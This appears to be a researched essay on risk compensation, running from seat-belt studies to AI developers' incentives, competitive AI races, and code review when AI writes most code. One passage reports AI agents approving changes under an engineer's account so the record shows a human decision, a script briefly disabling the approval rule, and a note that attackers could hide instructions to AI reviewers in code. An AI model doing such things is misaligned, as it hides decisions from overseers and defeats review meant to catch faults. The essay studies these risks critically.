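Better emergency cooling made a reactor of any given size safer, but it also made bigger reactors easier to accept. This second effect resembles risk compensation, which economists have studied mostly in drivers. Cars have gained one safety device after another, and governments keep detailed records of road deaths.

### How a driver chooses a speed

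A driver who goes faster arrives sooner but is more likely to crash. In the economists' account, she speeds up until saving another minute is no longer worth the extra danger. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill her, so going faster adds less danger than before, and she may speed up. This need not be a mistake, because she may understand the risk and prefer to use part of the added safety to save time.

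Suppose drivers have 100 crashes in every million trips, and one crash in ten kills the driver, so ten drivers die. A new device then halves the chance that a crash is fatal. The effect on deaths depends on how people drive afterwards:

| Situation | Crashes per million trips | Driver deaths | Share of expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 100 | 10 | – |
| Device, same driving | 100 | 5 | 0% |
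| Device, partial offset | 140 | 7 | 40% |
| Device, full offset | 200 | 10 | 100% |
| Device, more than full offset | 240 | 12 | 140% |

Drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel out the benefit of a device that halves the harm of each crash. That is a big change in behavior, which is one reason to expect drivers to offset only part of a safety device's benefit in most cases.

The device does not protect pedestrians, however. If crashes used to kill five pedestrians per million trips, they kill seven after the partial offset in the table. A 50 percent rise in crashes is enough to leave total deaths among drivers and pedestrians no lower than before. Researchers can also use pedestrian deaths to detect a change in driving that the fall in driver deaths would hide.

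The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) summarizes it as the claim that people adopt a fixed target level of fatality risk and adjust their driving to match. The theory predicts full offset for every safety device, whereas the economists' account allows any row of the table.

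A fixed target is hard to reconcile with the long decline in road deaths. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) estimate that the US fatality rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to about 94 percent. Wilde's theory would predict little if its defenders explained this decline by saying that the target itself fell over those 90 years.

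It is just as hard to believe that drivers never respond to how safe their cars are. In a well-known thought experiment, a government bans seat belts and fits every steering wheel with a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, and most people would presumably slow down.

### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, cars had to have a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a belt for every seat, a windshield that was hard to break through, and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman used past trends in deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without these rules. He then compared that estimate with the number who actually died.

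Peltzman was most confident of his finding that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that people in cars were safer in a crash but drove more riskily, and that the riskier driving killed more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In another version of the study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was a little more guarded, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

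Nobody can observe the death rate in a world without the regulations, so the answer depends heavily on the model that predicts it. Critics soon got different answers:

- Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data and found the conclusions unwarranted. Data that Peltzman had not considered suggested that the standards did reduce deaths.
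- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In a 2016 interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in today, he would ask her to redo it. He still defends the theory. He says his critics accept it too and disagree only about the size of the response in particular cases. He also objects to being taken for an opponent of seat belts.

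### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. Cohen and Einav compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

Cohen and Einav also had data on how many people actually wore belts. Simply comparing belt use with deaths can make belts look harmful, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, later got results of this kind from belt-use data and accepted the compensation theory. Cohen and Einav avoided the problem by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Belt use rose by about 11 percentage points under "secondary"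 laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense, and by about 22 points under "primary" laws, which let police stop a car for the missing belt alone.

Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, depending on how the figure is calculated. The federal government's estimate was 5,536. If careless driving explained the gap, it should also have killed more people outside the car, but Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on those deaths. Drivers may still have adjusted a little. Only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside, so a small rise would have been hard to detect.

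The result has held up fairly well. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced it and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. It found that primary laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 percent. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method. Most estimates of the effect on deaths outside the car were close to zero. But when populous states were given more weight, upgrading to a primary law was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis, as risk compensation would predict.

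Maheshri and Winston are much more critical of other road-safety research. Crash tests, which suggested that belts cut the risk of death by 45 percent, leave out the driver's behavior. Studies of police reports include only people who crashed. In the table above, a researcher with only crash reports would see the chance of death per crash fall from 10 to 5 percent in every row with the device, including the one where total deaths rose. Maheshri and Winston accept that comparisons between states can avoid this bias, but these can answer only a few questions because they need laws that changed at different times in different places.

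### Racing drivers, taxis and stability control

Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed than commuters do, because going slightly faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers grew more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. Economists who studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, also found strong evidence of compensation.

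Taxi drivers fall in between, since a faster trip leaves time for another fare. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, had about as many accidents as similar taxis without them. Maheshri and Winston report that in earlier work on ordinary motorists with Fred Mannering, they found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

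Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, seems to have done better. Using a model, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 99 percent of the people saved by vehicle technology were vehicle occupants, but that better brakes also saved pedestrians and cyclists, and stability control also saved motorcyclists. If drivers had used up all the benefit by driving more dangerously, deaths in those groups should have risen. These estimates are only indirect evidence of how people drove, though.

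These results suggest that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement, and that they offset more when they notice the protection and benefit from taking more risk. The evidence is stronger for the effect of benefit than for the effect of noticing. Racing drivers, who could win by taking more risk, did take more. Seat belts produced little measurable change in driving, even though nobody can overlook them. People can't deliberately respond to a device they don't know about, but these studies did not test the effect of noticing separately. Drivers may also need years to learn how much safer a car has become, so a study that ends early could miss part of the response.

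### Trammell's model of an AI developer

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out what the same choice might look like for a company that develops AI. In his model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely the company deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe that ends human civilization or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

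P = e<sup>−C/S</sup>

so more capability lowers it, and more safety work raises it. The company values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k, where k measures how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. It therefore tries to maximize

e<sup>−C/S</sup> × (C + k)

As C rises, the second factor grows and the first shrinks. The best balance is at

C = S − k

or at C = 0 if S is less than k. Whenever C is above zero, the probability of survival comes out as e<sup>−(1 − k/S)</sup>.

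If k is zero, the people at the company think life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe. They raise C in exact proportion to S, which fully offsets any safety work others do and keeps the probability of survival at e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37 percent. If k is negative, they think life without AI is even worse than a catastrophe, and safety work improves the odds of survival, but by less than it would if C stayed the same.

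In the more plausible case, k is positive, and safety work backfires. With k set to 1, the model gives these results:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

When safety S doubles from 2 to 4, the company could double capability C and keep the risk the same, but it triples C instead. Trammell compares safety work to a discount on capability. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may buy so many more of them that she buys fewer potatoes, which here stand for the probability of survival. The company is doing well by its own standards, because its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89 even as the chance of survival falls.

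Misjudgment can make the outcome worse. If k is zero and the company believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S, and the probability of survival drops to about 14 percent. But Trammell's main result does not depend on misjudgment, and in other cases misjudgment can reduce compensation.

The result holds only if the company gains from going further. Suppose C has a ceiling, because a more capable system would be impossible to build or too expensive. Once the company reaches the ceiling, it can't offset further safety work by raising C. With k at 1 and a ceiling of 3, the probability of survival falls to 47 percent when S reaches 4, then climbs to 69 percent at S = 8 and 90 percent at S = 30.

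Aviation may have followed a similar path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash in total. Early safety improvements made flying popular, so there were more flights that could crash. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly in response.

Trammell's condition for full or more than full offset is therefore that fear of an accident is already keeping developers' C far below its ceiling. He still expects offset to be partial in most cases, because the condition often fails and because developers take time to respond, so the risk is lower in the meantime. His possible example from AI is training models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more reliable and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

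Safety work by outsiders can also have little effect if companies respond by doing less of their own. Economists call this crowding out. It differs from risk compensation, in which the company builds something more dangerous. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post, points out that companies already have commercial reasons to fund some safety research, so outsiders who do similar work may change the total very little.

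### Competition between developers

The company in Trammell's model has no rivals. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and several co-authors developed the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which developers compete. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces it by asking readers to explain a hypothetical case. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer, and every company learns how to use it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

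In the model, a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets a developer build a higher-performing system at the old level of risk. A developer that doesn't do so may lose to one that does, so competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. In some versions of the model, total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

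A related paper shows more precisely why rivals cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe two states racing to build a powerful military technology. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Safety costs performance, so a state's performance is *x* − *s*. If one state leads by a performance margin *d*, its chance of winning is

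1 / (1 + e<sup>−md</sup>)

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if either side causes a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The symbol η stands for enmity, and at η = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. One of them then considers cutting its safety level to 0.6, which would give it a performance lead of 0.2. The outcome depends on the kind of race:

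| Decisiveness (*m*) | Enmity (η) | Chance of winning after the cut | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The safety cut benefits the state only in the second row, where a small lead matters a great deal and losing is as bad as a disaster. There, it raises the overall risk of disaster from 20 to about 35 percent, before the rival responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning about a rival's capability leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but if they discover they are close, they may drastically reduce safety to win.

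Trailing states don't always gamble, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of two rival states, a state that has fallen behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports some experimental evidence that falling behind led to less safe choices. The analysis behind that finding was not planned in advance, the race was short, and unsafe choices endangered only whoever made them.

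Cheaper computing, one of the main capability gains in AI, does not necessarily make such races more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models the effect of lowering developers' costs and finds that it depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. In some scenarios, lower prices lead to more safety.

### Are AI developers holding back?

The main reply to Trammell is that AI developers are hardly restrained today. If a company already builds the most capable system it can, better safety techniques don't let it go further, so they only make the system safer. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies already operate near the limit of performance.

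Trammell tentatively agreed that there was little restraint when he wrote. He expected more restraint once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. But he was describing much weaker systems than today's, and his reply may be becoming less convincing as models improve.

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post ("P(doom)" means the probability of a catastrophe), says that companies that value safety more test their models for longer before release, while laxer ones release sooner. A cautious company with a better safeguard might shorten its tests, which would be risk compensation. The post focuses more on the risk that cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones.

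Many kinds of safety research also show developers how dangerous a system is. A test that reveals an unexpected danger gives a company a reason to slow down, so Trammell's argument doesn't apply to such tests in the same way. He recommends them as one way to reduce risk without encouraging compensation. Another way is to combine safety work with a legal limit on capability.

It is also unclear how well a simple tradeoff between safety and performance describes developers' decisions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that safer designs can perform worse and recommends improving them to narrow the gap, adding that some designs may improve both safety and performance. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* finds that the tradeoff describes a reasonable developer in a hurry well, but not other situations,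 where the loss of usefulness may not be the main obstacle to a safety measure. It also argues that progress in capability can allow a reasonable developer to devote more to safety, which is roughly the opposite of the concern raised by risk compensation.

Evidence about drivers applies to engineering teams only by analogy. A driver chooses her speed alone and within seconds, and she may die if she gets it wrong. A company chooses a design over months, through managers, engineers and sometimes regulators. Much of the harm from a bad design may fall on people outside the company, which could make it more willing than a driver to offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. But a company can also write down a safety requirement and assign someone to enforce it, which few drivers do.

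The Therac-25 and the larger reactors look somewhat like cases of risk compensation, but cost and commercial pressure could explain both. Nobody measured how much safety the engineers would have kept if they had felt less secure. To measure risk compensation in AI, researchers could compare how soon a developer released its models, and how much freedom it gave them, before and after it adopted a better safeguard. They would also need to compare it with a similar developer that did not adopt the safeguard, much as Cohen and Einav needed states that had not yet passed a seat-belt law.

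## Code review when writing code becomes cheap

A driver with a safer car may drive faster, or she may drive more often. If she only drives more often, the number of crashes can go up even though she drives the same way on each trip. Economists have studied this response mostly in energy use, starting with an argument about coal. It now matters for software too, because AI has made code much easier to write.

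### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would not make Britain's coal last longer. His best example was the Scottish iron industry. Between 1830 and 1863, it cut its coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet its total coal consumption rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

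Economists call the lost part of an expected saving "rebound". If a new furnace should save 50 tons of coal but saves only 40, the rebound is 20 percent. When rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which is called the Jevons effect.

The size of the rebound depends on the elasticity of demand, η, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g*, so that the energy cost of a mile driven or a ton of iron falls by the same factor. With a constant elasticity, people buy *g*<sup>η</sup> times as much of the service, and each unit needs 1/*g* as much energy. Total energy use therefore changes by a factor of

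*g*<sup>η − 1</sup>

If efficiency doubles and people used 100 units of energy before, the results are:

| Elasticity (η) | Service bought | Energy used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 50 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 62 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 141 | 183% |

Total use rises only when the elasticity is above 1. A commuter whose new car burns half as much fuel won't drive twice as far, because she has only so many places to go. Elasticity is likely to be higher when the old price was too high for most potential users, as it presumably was for iron in 1830.

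Most modern evidence on energy shows rebound cancelling only part of the expected savings, as with the commuter. A true Jevons effect, as with Scottish iron, seems to be the exception. Steve Sorrell's 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, *The Rebound Effect*, put direct rebound for household heating, cooling and car travel in developed countries at probably less than 30 percent. That figure leaves out wider effects, such as people spending the money they save on other things that use energy. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound may wipe out more than half of the expected savings. These estimates are quite uncertain.

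AI may be one of the exceptions. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month, roughly 50 times as many as a year earlier. We can't calculate an elasticity from these figures, because the models also improved and many people were using them for the first time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that one software company's monthly spending on a single AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Unless the tool became more expensive to run, the company's developers used it at least 20 times as much.

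### The law of stretched systems

Jevons wrote about what buyers do when something gets cheaper, but inside an organization, managers often decide how to use a saving. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes a "law of stretched systems", an idea it credits to earlier researchers including Rasmussen and Hirschhorn. According to this law, every system is "stretched to operate at its capacity", so people soon turn any improvement into more activity at a faster pace.

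Woods's example comes from a history of the Gulf War. Designers meant much of the military equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used nearly every improvement to ask operators to do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods thinks the same account could have come from health care or air traffic control.

Researchers have seen this pattern repeatedly in workplaces, but it doesn't predict how much of an improvement people will use up. "Every system" is surely too strong. Still, if the law is even roughly right, it matters for safety, because spare time is often an unplanned safeguard. People with a few minutes to spare can look into something odd, and a manager who fills those minutes may not know they were useful.

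### More actions, each of them safer

For any repeated activity, expected harm is

number of actions × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month to its software, 2 percent of them cause a fault, and the average fault costs $5,000. The team has 20 faults a month, costing $100,000. Better tools then cut the failure rate to 0.5 percent, and the team makes ten times as many changes. Although each change is now a quarter as likely to cause a fault, the team has 50 faults a month, costing $250,000, or two and a half times as much as before.

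To keep harm constant, the team would have to cut the failure rate tenfold, limit the number of changes, or reduce the harm from each fault, for example by releasing changes to a few users first.

The team may still be right to accept the extra faults. If a change is worth $200 on average, the net benefit rises from $100,000 to $1.75 million a month. Total harm is a bigger concern when it falls on people who don't share the benefit, or when one failure could be disastrous.

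The example also assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of actions. This assumption is wrong if people have to check each action and can't keep up, as in code review.

### Why people could read all the code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it becomes part of the shared code. The author usually submits the change as a "pull request", and accepting it is called merging. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) dates the formal practice to a 1976 IBM paper and notes that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on it.

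Code review was practical because code took much longer to write than to read. If a change takes seven and a half hours to write and half an hour to review, review makes up 6 percent of the work. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour and review still takes half an hour, review makes up a third of the work. If writing takes six minutes, review makes up 83 percent.

Code review was a deliberate safeguard, but reviewers could keep up because people wrote code slowly, which nobody had planned as a safety measure. Similarly, the containment buildings of early nuclear reactors worked partly because the reactors were small.

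AI companies have seen some of the largest increases in code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The figure probably exaggerates the increase in useful work, because AI tools tend to write long-winded code, but reviewers have to read the extra code too. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites an Anthropic engineering post that reports over 30,000 merged changes a day. The company now runs its automated tests after merging code but before putting it into use.

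### A company that doubled its output

The best data on what happens to review come from a study by He and colleagues of an unnamed, mid-sized business software company. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. This made the pattern described by the law of stretched systems an explicit company goal.

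The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with others in the same month, and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because it reached everyone at once. Developers were also active about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

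The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had about 310 by the end, and these shares imply roughly the following numbers:

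| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

By this count, human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers took on much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Changes that still got a human comment did not move any faster. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

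One rough measure of quality is the number of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, often because it caused a problem. Company-wide, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but the number of reverts can still rise when output grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer had 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI and 1.4 times as many reverts. In the harm formula, the number of actions rose by 80 percent and the failure rate fell by about a fifth, so failures rose by 40 percent. If the failure rate fell by the same amount across the whole company, where volume more than tripled, total reverts more than doubled.

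This is a milder version of the example with 50 faults, and it is partly reassuring because the revert rate did not get worse even though people read a smaller share of the code. But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and choose to undo the change rather than fix it another way. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones. They found no sign that developers followed AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage.

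### Code that does not reach users

Exposure grows more slowly than the amount of code written, because much of that code never gets into a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. After adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made about 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and contributed to 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

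Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, which they estimate are poor substitutes for each other. A company can't make up for a shortage of reviewers by producing more code, so even unlimited code would increase finished software only up to a limit. On four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps overall but no increase in the total use of new apps.

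The human stages can act as a filter as well as a bottleneck, since code that never gets past review can't harm users. But if commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, the average release contains about twice as many commits as before, and so has more places where a fault could occur. (This figure is rough, because the data on releases cover fewer developers.) Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. That would be good for productivity, but it may also weaken the filter.

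### Who approved the change?

A rule that every change needs a second person's approval may protect less against careless automation than it appears to. Manji's study shows how a team can satisfy such a rule on paper without anyone knowing whether a person made the decision. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved each change. From October 3, 2026, GitHub enforced this rule on the main code. Excluding routine updates by a bot, the team merged 263 changes over the next two weeks, and all of them complied.

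For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. In 57 of these cases, the change also showed signs of AI authorship. An agent had submitted the approval and an agent had probably helped write the code, but the record showed two people. Manji cautions that this does not prove that 71 human decisions were missing, because he made some of the decisions himself, left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which.

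The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, and they did not always reflect a close reading either. One engineer had AI agents read the code and draft the reviews, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Both engineers said review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, but added little when they only read the code.

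The approval rule was also less of a structural safeguard than it seemed, because the agents' access included the power to switch it off. On September 29, before the strict period began, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from people, which would also make the records meaningful again. The company has not yet tried this. It is a single team of three, and Manji directed the agents he was studying, so his figures say little about how common the problem is. (Whether people pay attention when an agent asks permission to act, as opposed to submitting code, is a separate question.)

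Manji also cites research showing that most AI-written pull requests get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and another 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents. A human visibly took part in reviewing the other 16 percent.

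In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that humans visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the AI-written ones and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. The low figure in the larger sample therefore seems to have more to do with the projects than with AI. Some maintainers may also have read the code without leaving a comment, so the low figure doesn't show that people accept AI-written code without review. The comments themselves differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with less than 2 percent on human-written changes. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are evaluating the code.

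Reviewers do not seem to treat AI-written code as needing less checking. It is more likely that some people and companies now produce more code than others can read. At the company that doubled its output, an AI-written pull request was about as likely to get a human review as another by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects run by AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. The human review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

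### The case for automated review

Monperrus argues that developers should stop trying to read all AI-written code. He says human review was never as good as its reputation, citing research at Microsoft that found reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep errors in logic. An AI reviewer can read the whole file, its history and its tests without getting tired. In his view, requiring a human to approve AI-written code gives a false sense of security, because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too long. The growth of approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company is at least consistent with this. Monperrus would have an independent agent review most changes and have people review those that are risky or where the agent's assessment is uncertain.

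His paper makes an argument but has no new data. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, using 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half only later. The AI reviewers saw the original changes without being told that there was a bug. The best one, which used the model Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its five most important comments, at a cost of about $3 per change. A model from five months earlier, February 2026, identified 47.7 percent. The best reviewer also found 64.2 percent of the bugs that had escaped human review.

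Because Yang and colleagues chose the bugs in a way that fixed the human score at 50 percent, the AI score of 72 percent doesn't show that AI beats people by that margin. The test also includes only bugs that someone eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms. On private code from a large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project, AI reviewers did up to 25.5 percent worse.

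As the number of code changes grows, automated review has to catch a larger share of bugs to keep the number that escape constant. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all bugs, and the number of changes then triples, with as many bugs per change as before. The new system would have to catch five out of six bugs, or 83 percent. The best AI reviewer falls short of that on its own. Together with human reviewers it would reach 82 percent, by catching 64.2 percent of the bugs they miss. But this assumes that people still review every change, and the shortage of human reviewers was the original problem. Newer models may well close the gap, given how quickly the scores have risen.

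A harder problem is that the reviewer and the author may make the same mistakes. In one test, the code did not do what a comment in it and the description of the change said it should, yet every AI reviewer accepted it. Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to produce, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in a change. He suggests using several different models. That should help if their errors are independent, but the reviewers that failed this test included models from two companies.

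Reviewing code also teaches people how it works. Woods warns against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the system. If nobody reads the code, fewer people will understand it when it breaks. Monperrus thinks agents can explain the code on request, though he accepts that teams would need other ways to pass on informal knowledge.

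Yang and colleagues recommend unsupervised AI review only for narrow, low-risk changes, with an accountable human making the final decision on anything important. Monperrus also keeps human reviewers for high-risk changes, and disagrees with them mainly about how many changes are high-risk. It seems reasonable to let AI reviewers handle a growing share of routine changes, because the alternative is often a quick approval by someone who hasn't read the code. The case is weaker for private code, where the agents do worse, and for software whose failures could injure people.

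### Which outcomes nobody has measured

None of these studies measures harm. He et al. counted reverts and follow-up fixes but had no data on defects that reached customers, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. Demirer et al. could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, and Duma et al. looked at comments without following what happened to the code. For the harm formula, the studies provide good figures for the number of actions, weak ones for the failure rate and none for the loss per failure. The lack of data on security flaws is an especially large gap, since a flaw can go unnoticed for years and then do far more harm than an ordinary bug.

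Companies could fill part of this gap with existing records by tracing each serious incident to the change that caused it and noting whether a person, an AI or nobody had reviewed that change. They would have to account for people tending to review the riskier changes. A better test would be to assign low-risk changes at random to human review, AI review or both, and compare the faults that turn up over the following year.

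## Breaking tasks into small steps when the model no longer needs it

Code review catches mistakes after an agent has finished a change. A harness can catch them earlier by dividing a long job into small steps and checking each one. Early agents could hardly manage a long job without these steps, so developers got regular checks as a by-product of making the agents work. Once models could work for hours without help, the steps became overhead, and Anthropic removed some of them.

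### Why early agents worked in small steps

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes how agents used to fail on long jobs at Anthropic, where both authors work. Agents lost track of the task as their context windows filled up, or rushed to finish as they neared the limit. They tried to build too much at once and left features half done. They also approved their own incomplete work, such as a button with no working code behind it.

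Anthropic's harness of November 2025 dealt with this by keeping each session short. A first agent turned the request into a list of features, each marked as not yet passing its tests. Every later session began with an empty context window. The agent read the progress record, checked that the application still ran, picked one unfinished feature, built it and tested it in a browser. If the test succeeded, it saved the code and marked the feature as passing.

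*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) gives a condition for when splitting a task into *n* steps raises the chance of success:

P(whole task) < P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step *n*)

Each step can be easier than the same work inside the whole task, because the model sees only the material it needs for that step. Suppose a weak model completes a whole job 20 percent of the time but would complete each of ten separate steps 95 percent of the time. Splitting the job would triple its success rate to about 60 percent. A stronger model might complete the whole job 80 percent of the time and each step 97 percent of the time, with some failures caused by poor handoffs between steps. Splitting the job would then lower its success rate to about 74 percent. These success rates don't account for how much damage a failed attempt does or how soon anyone notices.

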